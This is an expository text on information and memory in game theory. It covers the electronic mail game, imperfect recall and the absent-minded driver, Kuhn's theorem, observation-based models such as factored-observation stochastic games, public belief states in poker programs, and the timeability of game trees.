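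If conditions are good, player 1's computer automatically sends a message to player 2's. Each computer then confirms every message it receives, including confirmations, but each message has a small probability ε of getting lost. The exchange stops at the first loss. Each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent and decides whether to attack.

A state is a pair of counts (t₁, t₂), and the observation functions are τ₁(t₁, t₂) = t₁ and τ₂(t₁, t₂) = t₂. Each bracket below is a cell, labelled with the count that the player sees:

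```
State        (0,0)   (1,0)   (1,1)   (2,1)   (2,2)   (3,2)   ...
Conditions    bad    good    good    good    good    good    ...
Player 1     [ 0 ]   [     1     ]   [     2     ]   [     3 ...
Player 2     [     0     ]   [     1     ]   [     2     ]   ...
```

The state (0, 0) has probability 1/2. In every other state, t₁ + t₂ − 1 messages arrived and the next was lost, so the probability is

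½ ε (1 − ε)^(t₁ + t₂ − 1).

Consider a player who sees a count of at least 1. Either this player's last message was lost, or it arrived and the reply was lost. The second case requires one more successful delivery, so its probability is smaller by a factor of 1 − ε. The probability that the player's own message was lost is therefore

1 / (1 + (1 − ε)) = 1 / (2 − ε),

which is slightly above 1/2. Losses are rare, but the player knows that one has occurred, and their own message was exposed to the risk before the reply was.

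The players' decisions now follow one after another, from left to right in the diagram:

1. Player 1 sees 0. Conditions are bad, so player 1 does not attack.
2. Player 2 sees 0. Conditions are bad with probability 1/(1 + ε). Attacking would pay at most (εM − L)/(1 + ε), which is negative, so player 2 does not attack.
3. Player 1 sees 1. With probability 1/(2 − ε), player 2 sees 0 and will not attack. Attacking would pay at most ((1 − ε)M − L)/(2 − ε), which is negative because L > M, so player 1 does not attack.
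4. Player 2 sees 1. With probability 1/(2 − ε), player 1 also sees 1 and will not attack. The calculation is the same as in step 3, and so is the conclusion.

The same calculation applies to each higher message count, using the preceding decision. In the only Bayesian Nash equilibrium, neither player attacks, however many messages have arrived. If good conditions were common knowledge, attacking together would be an equilibrium.

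In Rubinstein's original game, the right action is different in each state. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, derives an equilibrium in which both players always choose the action that suits the more likely state. The states can be almost equally likely, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, which uses probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49.

### Why one message can be better than many

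Without the confirmations, player 1's computer sends a single message. Suppose M = 1, L = 2 and ε = 0.01. If player 2 attacks whenever the message arrives, player 1's expected payoff from attacking in good conditions is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97. When the message arrives, player 2 knows that conditions are good and that player 1 will attack. Attacking together is therefore an equilibrium, although not attacking is also one.

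Without confirmations, player 1 has two cells, {(0,0)} and the set of all other states. Player 2's cells are {(0,0), (1,0)} and the set of all other states. The confirmations refine both partitions, and this eliminates the equilibrium in which the players attack.

Confirmations add levels of knowledge but reduce each player's confidence about the other. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet measured closeness to common knowledge by common p-belief. An event is common p-belief when everyone gives it probability at least p, everyone gives probability at least p to everyone doing so, and so on. When a single message arrives, good conditions are common 0.99-belief. With confirmations, they are never even common 0.5-belief, because each player thinks it more likely than not that their own last message was lost. Liang therefore presents Rubinstein's result as depending on one definition of "almost common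 knowledge".

### Objections and evidence

Rubinstein called the example paradoxical. After twenty messages have arrived, it seems odd to hold back because of what someone would have done if none had arrived.

One objection is that real people choose whether to reply. In *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, Binmore and Samuelson (2001) make messages voluntary and costly. They find several equilibria, including one in which one player sends a single message and the players coordinate whenever it arrives. By contrast, *Faulty Communication* finds that coordination remains impossible with more realistic timing and with more than two players, and possibly even when players choose whether to communicate.

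*Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game* (2015) gives the players further clues about the messages. For example, a general might see that the messenger has safely crossed the first valley. The players then also have to coordinate on how much weight to give such clues.

The induction also requires players to be very confident in each other's reasoning. With M = 1, L = 2 and ε = 0.01, a player should attack if the other will do so with probability at least 2/3. Suppose the other player is sure to attack if the lost message was the reply. The player should then attack if they believe the other would also attack about one time in three when the lost message was not the reply. A modest chance that someone stops following the argument can therefore stop the induction.

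But the chain can be short. Ray describes a game with three states, α, β and γ, whose probabilities are 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13. Player 1 cannot tell β from γ, and player 2 cannot tell α from β. In β and γ, the players could get 2 each by coordinating on one pair of actions or 1 each by coordinating on another. In α, player 1 always does better with the action from the worse pair. In α and β, player 2 gives α a probability of 3/4, and so also chooses the action from that pair. In β and γ, player 1 gives β a probability of 3/4, and so makes the same choice. In γ, both players know that they could get 2 each, but they get 1 each.

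In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) tested how people behave in a game with the same kind of overlapping cells. Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only their own arrival time. They like to meet in the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go to the office. Someone who arrives at 8:50 has a colleague who may arrive at 9:00, so the canteen is risky. That makes it risky at 8:40 as well, and so on back to 8:10. They can rule out a mismatch only if both always go to the office.

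The researchers recruited 680 people online to play up to ten rounds in pairs. Each player began with a $10 bonus and lost a little for matching in the canteen, slightly more for matching in the office, and up to $9.21 for a mismatch. The penalty also depended on the player's stated confidence. Two players who always chose the office and reported full confidence would each have kept $9.80. The average player kept $2.36, and only 46 of the 340 pairs finished all ten rounds with money left.

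Another 122 students played up to 30 rounds for imaginary money and behaved similarly. Across the three groups, about 90% of players chose the canteen at 8:40 and about half at 8:50. They did not move towards the safe plan with experience. When the researchers asked which arrival time would make the canteen safe if the colleagues could agree in advance, fewer than 4% answered that there was no such time.

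The players clearly did not follow the induction, but many of their choices were reasonable given how others played. Someone who arrived at 8:40 had a colleague who arrived either at 8:30 and almost certainly chose the canteen, or at 8:50 and chose it half the time. Going to the canteen therefore matched the colleague's choice about three times in four. Mismatches were concentrated at 8:50, where they affected almost half the pairs, and players who were confident of a match lost the most when they were wrong.

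## Observations during play and the role of memory

In longer games, players make one observation after another, and they can combine these only if they remember the earlier ones. Let oᵢ(h) be what player i observes on reaching the history h. The earlier list Oᵢ(h), of everything player i has seen and done so far, is the player's observation history. It grows in two ways:

- If player i takes the action a at h, the list gains a and then the new observation oᵢ(ha), where ha is the history h followed by a.
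- If anyone else moves, the list gains only player i's new observation, if there is one.

Let h be a decision point of player i, and let g range over all of player i's decision points. If the player forgets nothing, the information set at h is, as before, {g : Oᵢ(g) = Oᵢ(h)}. If the player remembers only the latest observation, it is {g : oᵢ(g) = oᵢ(h)}. Kovarik and Lisy define both kinds of set.

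Suppose a bettor glimpses a coin before a cup covers it. The bettor then drops one or two chips into a closed box, and the dealer asks for a bet on heads or tails.

```
                     nature
                  /          \
             heads            tails
               |                |
            bettor            bettor
            /    \            /    \
           1      2          1      2
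           |      |          |      |
        bettor  bettor    bettor  bettor
```

The bettor has two decision points when choosing the stake and four when placing the bet:

| What the bettor retains | Information sets for the stake | Information sets for the bet | Pure strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | {heads}, {tails} | Four sets of one point each | 2⁶ = 64 |
| The latest observation | {heads}, {tails} | One set of all four points | 2³ = 8 |

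If the chips lay on the table instead, the latest observation would include the stake. The forgetful bettor would then have two information sets for the bet, {(heads, 1), (tails, 1)} and {(heads, 2), (tails, 2)}, and would still not know how the coin had landed.

A referee could also repeat the whole observation history at every turn. The latest observation would then include all the earlier ones, so a bettor with no memory would have the same information sets as one with perfect memory.

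### Separating the rules from the players

The dealer shows both bettors the same things, so they differ only in memory. But a game tree represents this difference with the same dashed lines it uses for a coin hidden under a cup. Battigalli and Generoso (2024), in *Information flows and memory in games*, object to mixing memory with observation in this way. They want a description of the rules that does not depend on who is playing. Economists already separate tastes from rules. The rules of an auction determine who pays what, and the modeller adds each bidder's attitude to money separately.

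Kuhn wrote in 1953 that with perfect recall each player "is allowed by the rules of the game to remember" what they knew and chose earlier. Battigalli and Generoso reply that it is unclear how rules could stop anyone from remembering.

In their model, the rules give each player i a feedback function fᵢ, which assigns a message to each sequence of actions after which the player learns something. From the message, the player learns about earlier play and which actions are now available. The observation history consists of the player's messages and own actions, in order, with fᵢ in place of oᵢ.

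Feedback is perfect if the messages let a player work out exactly what the others have done. It is cumulative if each new message also includes everything the player has already seen and done. Chess and repeated sealed-bid auctions provide examples of all four combinations:

| | Cumulative | Not cumulative |
|---|---|---|
| **Perfect** | Online chess with a log of all moves | Friendly chess without a written record |
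| **Not perfect** | Auctions in which bidders get a list of all winning bids and their own bids so far | Auctions in which bidders hear only the latest winning bid |

Feedback in friendly chess is perfect but not cumulative, because the players see each move and the resulting position but know the earlier moves only if they memorised them. The same is true of blindfold chess, where the players hear each move and must work out the position from memory. A player who loses track may attempt an illegal move. Battigalli and Generoso suggest that the rules could let players announce any move and make an illegal one lose the game. The available actions then do not depend on the players' memory.

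A working paper with the same title, Battigalli and Generoso (2021), has a simple example of forgetting. Alice leaves home and either locks the door or does not. Later she can't remember whether she did and must decide whether to go back and check.

```
                  Alice
           lock /       \ don't lock
               /         \
           Alice - - - - Alice
           /   \         /   \
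       check   don't  check  don't
               check         check
```

Alice observes her own first action, so her observation histories at the two later points differ. The dashed line joins these points because she has forgotten that action and nothing reminds her of it, not because the rules hide it.

### Describing memory

Battigalli and Generoso add memory as a separate part of the model. For each list of observations and actions, a memory correspondence gives the set of lists that the player cannot afterwards rule out. Suppose someone sees the digits 1, 0, 1 and knows that there were at most three digits, each 0 or 1:

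| What the person retains | Lists they consider possible |
|---|---|
| Everything | 101 |
| The last digit and the number of digits | 001, 011, 101, 111 |
| How often each digit came up | 011, 101, 110 |
| Which digits came up | 01, 10, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 |

Each kind of memory in the table divides the possible lists into non-overlapping cells, so combining it with a feedback function partitions the player's decision points. This partition is either the same as the one for perfect memory or coarser.

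Other kinds of memory don't produce partitions. A person may confuse similar lists, such as by remembering a number only to within one, or may misremember and rule out what really happened. Battigalli and Generoso's model can include such people, unlike a tree with information sets. The model's only general requirement is that players remember the latest message, because they need it to know what they can do.

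### Perfect recall

Perfect recall can be defined from the game tree alone. Player i's experience at a decision point h is the sequence of information sets the player has passed through and the actions they took there, ending with the information set that contains h. The player has perfect recall if their experience is the same at any two decision points in the same information set.

Alice does not have perfect recall, because two of her later points are in the same information set, but one has "lock" in its experience and the other has "don't lock". Player 1 in Kuhn poker does have perfect recall. For example, if player 1 holds the Queen and faces a bet, then under both possible deals player 1 has already been in the information set {QJ, QK} and passed.

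Battigalli and Generoso prove that perfect memory implies perfect recall. Suppose g and h have the same observation history. If both lists are cut just before one of the player's own actions, the shorter lists are also equal, so the player was in the same information set at that turn and then took the same action. This holds for every earlier turn, so the two experiences are equal.

They also prove the converse, that every partition with perfect recall can arise from some feedback function and a perfect memory. One way is to tell the player only the name of the current information set at each turn. The observation history then equals the experience. Two points in the same set have equal experiences because of perfect recall, and two points in different sets have experiences with different last entries.

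Partitions without perfect recall require a different kind of memory. The player can again be told the name of the current information set at each turn, but now remembers only the latest message. This produces any partition a game tree may contain, including Alice's.

Perfect recall can come from cumulative feedback as well as from a good memory. Battigalli and Generoso (2022), in a revision of the working paper, show that cumulative feedback guarantees perfect recall even for players who remember only the latest message.

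### One partition, two explanations

Suppose Chloe chooses either Ann or Bob, and the chosen person plays left or right. Dave moves next. His information sets are {(Ann, left), (Bob, left)} and {(Ann, right), (Bob, right)}, so he knows what was played but not who played it. Battigalli and Generoso give two explanations:

- The rules tell Dave only the action.
- The rules tell Dave everything, but he forgets the name before his turn.

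Dave has perfect recall in both cases because he moves only once, so there are no earlier turns at which his experience could differ between two points. Perfect recall therefore does not guarantee a good memory, because the formal property covers only what a player knew at their own turns.

If Dave forgets names, someone redesigning the game could split his information sets by writing the names down or displaying them on a screen, but a notebook would not help if the rules never give him the name.

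Alice's partition has a second explanation. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) recounts John Isbell's idea that a single player may be an organisation whose agents share the same interests but cannot always communicate. If one member of a household leaves home and another later wonders about the door, the tree is the same as Alice's, although nobody has forgotten anything.

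### Kuhn's theorem

A player using a mixed strategy picks a plan at random before play, while a player using a behaviour strategy makes a separate random choice at each information set. By Kuhn's theorem, if a player has perfect recall, each strategy of one kind has a counterpart of the other kind that gives every ending the same probability, whatever the other players do.

To turn a mixed strategy into a behaviour strategy, consider an information set I. Say that a plan allows I if none of its actions would prevent play from reaching I. The behaviour strategy should choose the action a at I with probability

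P(the plan allows I and chooses a there) / P(the plan allows I).

If the denominator is zero, any probabilities will do. With perfect recall, every point in I requires the same earlier actions from the player, so a plan that allows one point to be reached allows them all to be reached. The numerator at one turn is also the denominator at the player's next turn. Multiplying the player's probabilities along a path therefore cancels these terms and leaves the probability that the mixed strategy selects a plan with all the player's actions on that path.

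Suppose Alice tosses a fair coin to choose between two plans, "lock and don't check" and "don't lock and check". If she has a good memory, she can get the same result by locking with probability 1/2 and checking exactly when she has not locked.

If she forgets, a behaviour strategy consists of a probability p of locking and a single probability q of checking. To match the mixed strategy, she must never lock and then check, so pq = 0. But then she either never locks (p = 0) or never checks (q = 0), so she cannot follow each of the two plans with probability 1/2.

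This can lower the expected payoff she can guarantee against an opponent. Suppose a rival guesses which of the two plans Alice will carry out, and she gets 1 if she carries out the other plan and 0 otherwise. The mixed strategy guarantees her an expected payoff of 1/2. With a behaviour strategy, the probabilities of carrying out the plans are p(1 − q) and (1 − p)q. Their product is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller of the two is at most 1/4, and she can guarantee no more than that.

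To carry out the mixed strategy, Alice must remember which plan the coin selected, and from this she could work out whether she locked the door. A modeller who gives her this strategy therefore assumes that she can remember the plan but can't use it to infer what she did.

Someone deciding alone usually does not need to randomise. Isbell showed that if no information set can occur twice in one play, some pure strategy is at least as good as any behaviour strategy.

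### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example has an information set that occurs twice. A driver plans a trip home along a road with two exits. The first leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. A driver who passes both exits must spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and a driver who reaches one cannot remember whether there was another before it.

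```
first junction --- continue --- second junction --- continue --- motel: 1
      |                               |
     exit                            exit
      |                               |
  danger: 0                        home: 4
```

Both junctions are in one information set, so a pure strategy must prescribe the same action at each. "Exit" gives 0 and "continue" gives 1. A mixed strategy averages these and cannot give more than 1. With a behaviour strategy that continues with probability p at each junction, the expected payoff is

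(1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p².

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. The driver then gets home with probability 2/9, which no mixed strategy can achieve, so Kuhn's theorem also fails in the other direction. Kuhn's own model excludes this game because it does not allow one path to pass through two points of the same information set.

Battigalli and Generoso reconstruct the information set from the messages a player receives and the player's memory. At both junctions the driver receives the message "You are at a crossing". The observation history is (crossing) at the first junction and (crossing, continue, crossing) at the second, so a driver with perfect memory could tell them apart, but one who remembers only the latest message could not. An observation history that includes the player's own actions grows with every turn, so a player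 can reach the same information set twice only by forgetting.

### Should the driver change the plan?

Suppose first that the driver cannot randomise and has decided always to continue. On reaching a junction, the driver thinks it is equally likely to be either one. Exiting now has an expected payoff of 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, while continuing as planned gives 1. The driver therefore wants to exit, despite having learned nothing unexpected, since the journey was certain to include a junction. But a driver who always reasoned this way would have left at the first junction, so this must be that junction, and it would be better to continue.

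Randomising does not remove the difficulty. If the driver continues with probability 2/3, there are on average two visits to the second junction for every three to the first. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore give the first junction a probability of 0.6. Suppose the driver now considers a new probability p of continuing, to apply at this junction and at any later one. The expected payoff is

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

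Keeping the probability of continuing at 2/3 gives an expected payoff of 1.6, but changing it to 1/3 gives 1.8. Continuing with probability 4/9 is the only plan that the driver would not want to change in this way. Its expected payoff at the start of the journey is 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the 4/3 expected from continuing with probability 2/3.

The economists Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that planning and acting involve different considerations but that there is no paradox. They argued that a driver at one junction can determine the action only there, and that any reasoning the driver follows at one junction must also apply at the other. The driver should therefore take the behaviour at the other junction as given. If it is to continue with probability 2/3, the choices compare as follows:

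- Exiting now gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.
- Continuing now gives 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

The driver is indifferent and so has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein also describe this approach in their original paper and prove that the best plan always passes its test.

The 1.8 figure assumes that the driver followed the old plan at any earlier junction and follows the new one from now on. Since the junctions look the same and the driver remembers nothing, any reason to change plans now would seem to apply at an earlier junction too. A driver who always changed to 1/3 would average 4 × 1/3 − 3 × 1/9 = 1, worse than keeping to the original plan. This supports Aumann, Hart and Perry's conclusion about what to do, but it does not show that their account of what a driver controls is the only possible one.

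Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver’s Paradox*, discuss several other replies:

- **Itzhak Gilboa** treated the driver as two agents, either of whom may be the first to act. Their only symmetric equilibrium is to continue with probability 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein object that the agents also have an equilibrium in which one always exits and the other always continues. It gives an average of 2, which the driver cannot achieve.
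- **Joseph Halpern** considered a driver who reviews the plan only at the first junction. The driver then gives that junction probability 1, and the original plan remains best. Piccione and Rubinstein ask why a driver who reviews the plan and keeps it should rule out being at the second junction.
- **Barton Lipman** described an approach in which the strategy chosen now also applies later, which leads to exiting with probability 5/9. He rejected the idea that there is one true way to model such a driver.

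Piccione and Rubinstein wrote that they were "still confused" about the resolution, but they saw agreement on their main point, that without perfect recall a modeller must specify when a player makes decisions and whether the player can change a plan. With perfect recall, these details make no difference, because the best plan at the start remains best throughout.

### What to believe at a junction

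The driver values the journey at 4/3 before setting out but at 1.6 on reaching a junction. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern noted that the driver would therefore refuse a payment of 4/3 to stop at the junction, although the same payment had seemed fair before the journey. The values differ because the probability of 0.6 comes from counting visits to junctions. Journeys that end at home or in the motel include two visits, so they count twice, while those that end at the first exit count once.

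An alternative is to divide the probability of each journey equally among the junctions it passes. The first junction then has probability 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3, and the average value of the journey is again 4/3.

But these beliefs can lead someone to accept a losing series of bets. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a traveller will pass one junction or two identical ones. Under the alternative rule, a traveller at a junction assigns probability 1/2 to the one-junction route. At each junction, the traveller is offered a bet that wins 1.1 if the route has one junction and loses 1 if it has two. The traveller accepts each time, expecting to gain 0.05. But over the whole route, the traveller is equally likely to win 1.1 or lose 2, an average loss of 0.45. A traveller who counted visits would assign probability 1/3 to the one-junction route and refuse the bet.

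### Forgetting a chance move

A player can also come to dislike a plan partway through a game in which no information set occurs twice. Suppose a bettor sees the result of a fair coin toss and can stop or go on. Stopping pays 2 after heads and 0 after tails. A bettor who goes on forgets the result and must then bet on what it was, winning 3 for a correct bet on heads, 4 for a correct bet on tails and nothing for a wrong bet. The best plan is to stop after heads, go on after tails and bet on tails, for an average payoff of (2 + 4)/2 = 3. But a bettor who sees heads would prefer to go on and bet on heads, for a payoff of 3 instead of 2.

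Whether this is possible depends on what the bettor can remember of a decision. Pierpaolo Battigalli's reply to the driver example assumes that players cannot change what they will do at later information sets that the original plan might reach. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a case where this assumption may fail. An officer who sees a battlefield may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to send the order to fire. Similarly, the bettor might forget the coin but remember the decision to bet on heads. The information set shows that the bettor has forgotten the coin, but not whether the bettor remembers a change of plan.

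### Observation rules with finite machinery

Without a limit on the number of possible observations, every partition with perfect recall comes from some observation rule. This is no longer true if the rule must work with a fixed, finite set of observations in a game that never ends. Berwanger and Doyen (2020), in *Observation and Distinction Representing Information in Infinite Games*, compare two kinds of machine, each with finitely many internal states:

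- An observation machine reads the moves one at a time and gives the player one of finitely many observations after each move.
- A comparison machine reads two histories side by side and determines whether the player can tell them apart.

The player is assumed to forget nothing and always know how many moves have been made. Any observation machine can be turned into a comparison machine by running two copies of it, one on each of two histories, and separating the histories as soon as the observations differ. If the original machine has size m, the new machine's size is at most proportional to m².

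The reverse is not always possible. Suppose each move is a, b or c. Until the first c, the player knows only how many moves have been made. The first c reveals the entire history, and the player sees every move after that. A comparison machine needs only a few internal states here, because it just has to check whether the two histories are identical or neither contains a c.

After n moves without a c, the player has one information set containing 2ⁿ histories. If the next move is c, the player learns which of them occurred, so this set has at least 2ⁿ possible successors. An observation machine with k observations can produce at most k successors from any information set. For large enough n, 2ⁿ exceeds k, so the machine cannot produce all of these successors. The same problem arises if one player can send another their whole observation history in a single message.

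Berwanger and Doyen prove that a comparison machine has an equivalent observation machine exactly when some fixed number limits how many successors any information set can have. If the limit is n, they show that a machine with finitely many states can give the successors of each set different numbers from 1 to n, in a fixed order, and tell the player the number of the one that occurs. They also give a procedure for checking whether such a limit exists, which takes exponential time in the size of the comparison machine.

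Even when an observation machine exists, it may have to be much larger than a comparison machine. Suppose each move is a or b, and the player learns nothing until after the kth move, when all k moves are revealed at once. A comparison machine needs only about 2k internal states, because it only has to remember whether the histories have differed and how many moves it has read. An observation machine must be able to report any of 2ᵏ different sequences, so it needs 2ᵏ observations and about as many internal states. Berwanger and Doyen's general construction can produce a machine of up to triply exponential size.

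## Games specified by states and observations

Berwanger and Doyen's observation machine follows the play and gives a player an observation after each move. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by acting in a shared environment, usually describe games in a similar way. They specify how the situation changes and what each player sees of it, and may never draw a game tree. Kovařík and colleagues linked such descriptions to game trees by defining the factored-observation stochastic game, which can be converted mechanically into a tree.

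### The model

A factored-observation stochastic game has these parts:

- a set of players
- a set of world states, one of which is the initial state
- for each world state w, the players who act there and the actions open to each of them
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next world state w′ when the players take the actions a in w
- a reward function, which gives what each player receives for the actions a in w
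- an observation function, which gives each player a private observation, and all players a shared public observation, when play moves from w to w′ through a

A world state describes the situation at one moment, whereas a state ω in a Bayesian game fixes all of nature's opening move. Several players may act in the same world state, and a player's payoff is the sum of their rewards. "Factored" refers to the split between private and public observations. Without the split, the model is essentially the older partially observable stochastic game. Players there have the same information and choices as in the factored model, but nothing marks which observations they share.

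Suppose Ann and Ben bet repeatedly on the bent coin. In each round a croupier tosses it under a cup and lets only Ann look. Ann and Ben then bet on heads or tails at the same moment, and each wins or loses 1. The croupier lifts the cup, reads out both bets, and closes the table with probability 1/2. Otherwise another round begins. Four world states are enough:

| From | To heads | To tails | To closed |
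|---|---|---|---|
| start | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| heads or tails | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

After each round, the public observation consists of the old coin, both bets and whether the table has closed. Ann's private observation is the new coin. Ben has no private observations.

### Unrolling the model into a tree

Kovařík and colleagues derive the tree as follows:

1. Put simultaneous moves in order, as in the conversion of a Bayesian game. A chance move then draws the next world state, and the players receive their rewards and observations.
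2. List the histories. Each sequence of moves from the start is a separate point, even if many sequences lead to the same world state.
3. For each player, group all points with the same observation history, including points where someone else moves.
4. Group all points with the same sequence of public observations. These groups are the public sets.
5. Add up the rewards along each complete history and write the totals at its end.

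The four world states of the coin game unroll into an infinite tree, because nothing limits the number of rounds. If Ann comes first in the order, the first round has these cells:

| | Ann's cells | Ben's cells | Public sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's turn | {heads}, {tails} | {heads, tails} | {heads, tails} |
| Ben's turn | Four sets of one point each | One set of all four points | One set of all four points |

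The first round can end in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, since the coin and each of the two bets can be heads or tails. In the second round, Ann has 8 × 2 = 16 decision points, one for each combination of first-round ending and new coin toss, and she can tell them all apart. Ben has 32, because Ann has also placed a new bet by the time he moves. These 32 points form eight information sets of four, one set for each way the first round ended.

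Every player's partition refines the public one, since each player sees all the public observations. Kovařík and colleagues call a tree with all these partitions an augmented extensive-form game. By their Theorem 3.6, unrolling a factored-observation stochastic game always produces an augmented tree that has perfect recall and in which no public set contains two points on the same path. Conversely, every augmented tree with both properties is the unrolling of some such game. The second property means that everyone notices when a move has taken place, even if they don't learn what it was.

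### What a classical tree leaves out

The standard game tree, which Kovařík and colleagues call classical, has information sets only for the player about to move. For the first round of the coin game, it includes Ann's cells on her turn and Ben's cells on his. It omits all the public sets and what each player knows while the other is betting.

Different games can therefore have the same classical tree. In an example by Kovarik and Lisy, a referee draws card A or card B and turns it face up. Player 1 has one second to bet a dollar or give up, and player 2 then has one second to do the same. Player 1 wins all bets if the card is A, and player 2 wins them if it is B. Player 2 has two seconds to think about the card, one during each turn. Now suppose player 2 must keep their eyes closed until their own turn, when they see the card and what player 1 did:

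| | Player 2's cells during player 1's turn | Player 2's cells during player 2's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes open | {A}, {B} | Four sets of one point each |
| Eyes closed | {A, B} | Four sets of one point each |

The classical tree contains only the right-hand column, so it is the same for both rules. The extra second can help a person or program that uses the opponent's turn to plan, but not the perfectly rational player of game theory, who needs no time to calculate.

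The classical tree also omits how the players learned something. Suppose a dealer either shows a card to both players together or whispers its name to each of them separately. The card is common knowledge in both versions, because the rules guarantee that the dealer tells both players. But it is a public observation only in the first version, where each player who sees the card also sees that the other player sees it. In the second version, one has to compare the two players' partitions to find that the card is common knowledge. The classical tree is the same for both versions, although their public sets differ.

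If the rules are not known, what each player knows privately may not be common knowledge. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a traveller who knows that a friend would happily collect them from the airport, while the friend knows that the traveller would be glad of it. Unless they have talked about it, the traveller should probably take a taxi.

Researchers have tried to recover the missing partitions from the classical tree. One rule assumes that players learn nothing between their own turns. Kovarik and Lisy applied it to a hand of Texas hold'em in which both players made only the standard bets. They expected 12 public states along this history, but the rule produced five, which did not match the rounds of the game. The opposite rule assumes that players learn as much as possible as early as possible, but some trees have several most informative versions, so it does not always identify a single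 one. Kovarik and Lisy therefore prefer to take the observations from the original game.

### Why poker programs need public sets

A chess program can look ahead from the current position alone, but a poker program has to consider more than its own information set. Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker passes, and player 2 holds the Jack and is considering a bluff. The bluff works against the Queen only if player 1 would fold, and that decision depends on how often player 2 would bet with the King.

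Continuing in this way reaches all six deals, because a chain of links connects them. It never reaches a history in which player 1 bet, because both players saw the pass. The six points after the pass form a public set, and a program can analyse everything below it as a smaller game. The links alternate between the two players' partitions at these points, but the classical tree shows only player 2's partition there, because it is player 2's turn.

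The smaller game also needs starting probabilities. Kovařík and colleagues give each player a range, a probability distribution over what that player may have observed and done. If player 1 always bets with the King and never with the other cards, player 1's range after a pass is 1/2 for the Jack, 1/2 for the Queen and 0 for the King. A public state together with every player's range is called a public belief state.

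In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards from a deck of 52, so there are 1,326 possible hands. Before any shared card appears, two players can hold 1,326 × 1,225 = 1,624,350 pairs of hands. Two ranges, one per player, describe the same situation with 2,652 numbers, but they omit the constraint that the players cannot hold the same card.

DeepStack reached expert level at two-player no-limit poker, and Libratus beat top professionals. Both programs depended on dividing the game in this way. According to Kovařík and colleagues, the programs' designers avoided the limits of the classical tree by using concepts specific to poker, such as dealing cards. This worked well for poker but made the methods hard to transfer to other games.

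### The case for the simpler tree

A strategy specifies actions only at a player's own turns, so the extra partitions do not affect the payoffs or the Nash equilibria. They also make no difference to some important algorithms, such as counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program plays against itself many times. At each information set, the program tracks how much better each action would have done than its current strategy, and shifts probability towards the actions that would have done better. In two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, the average of its strategies approaches an equilibrium. Kovařík and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the same strategy in a factored-observation stochastic game as in its classical tree, provided players can work out their rewards from what they observe.

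Games also differ in how much information is public. In *Revisiting Game Representations*, Kovařík, Milec and colleagues (2021) study a version of the algorithm that goes through public states instead of individual histories. It was much faster than the ordinary version on part of a poker game, but they expect little advantage in games such as blind chess, where players share few observations. They also warn that published results may exaggerate how fast these algorithms would be in other games, because two of the most popular tests, poker and liar's dice, have plenty of public information.

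The same paper recommends the simplest model that captures a game's structure. For rock-paper-scissors this is a three-by-three matrix, since a tree needs 13 histories and two information sets. A matrix is not the simplest model for Kuhn poker, because a mixed strategy over a player's 64 pure strategies takes 63 numbers to describe, while a behaviour strategy takes six, one for each information set. By this standard, there is reason to add public sets when dividing up a large game, but not when finding the equilibria of a small one.

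### Games that cannot run on a clock

Classical trees can also represent games that nobody could run with players who can tell the time. *Timeability of Extensive-Form Games* (Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer, 2018) describes one in which a fair coin decides who moves first. Each player in turn guesses whether they are first or second, and gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. Neither player learns how the coin landed or what the other has done.

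```
                nature
          1/2 /        \ 1/2
             /          \
         heads          tails
           |              |
        player 1       player 2
           |              |
        player 2       player 1
```

Each line below a player stands for both possible guesses. Each player's decision points form a single information set. Both players have perfect recall because each moves only once. Each has an expected payoff of 1/2 whatever they guess. But if the organiser asks one player at one o'clock and the other at two, and both know this timetable, they can look at their watches and always guess correctly.

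A timing assigns every point in the tree a time at least one unit later than that of the point before it. It is exact if all points in the same information set have the same time, so that a player who sees a clock learns nothing more about which of those points has been reached. Suppose the coin game had an exact timing, with player 1's information set at time t₁ and player 2's at time t₂. After heads, player 2 moves second, so t₂ ≥ t₁ + 1. After tails, player 1 moves second, so t₁ ≥ t₂ + 1. Together these imply t₁ ≥ t₁ + 2, which is impossible.

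The general test uses a diagram with one dot for each information set. An arrow runs from one dot to another if a point in the first set comes directly before a point in the second. Jakobsen and colleagues prove that an exact timing exists precisely when no path of arrows returns to its starting dot. In the coin game, the arrows form a cycle:

```
player 1's set  --- after heads --->  player 2's set
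      ^                                     |
      |____________ after tails ____________|
```

If player 1 moves only after heads, the lower arrow disappears. Player 1 can then move at time 1 and player 2 at time 2. After tails, nobody moves at time 1, and player 2 still moves at time 2. A computer can run this test in time proportional to the size of the tree.

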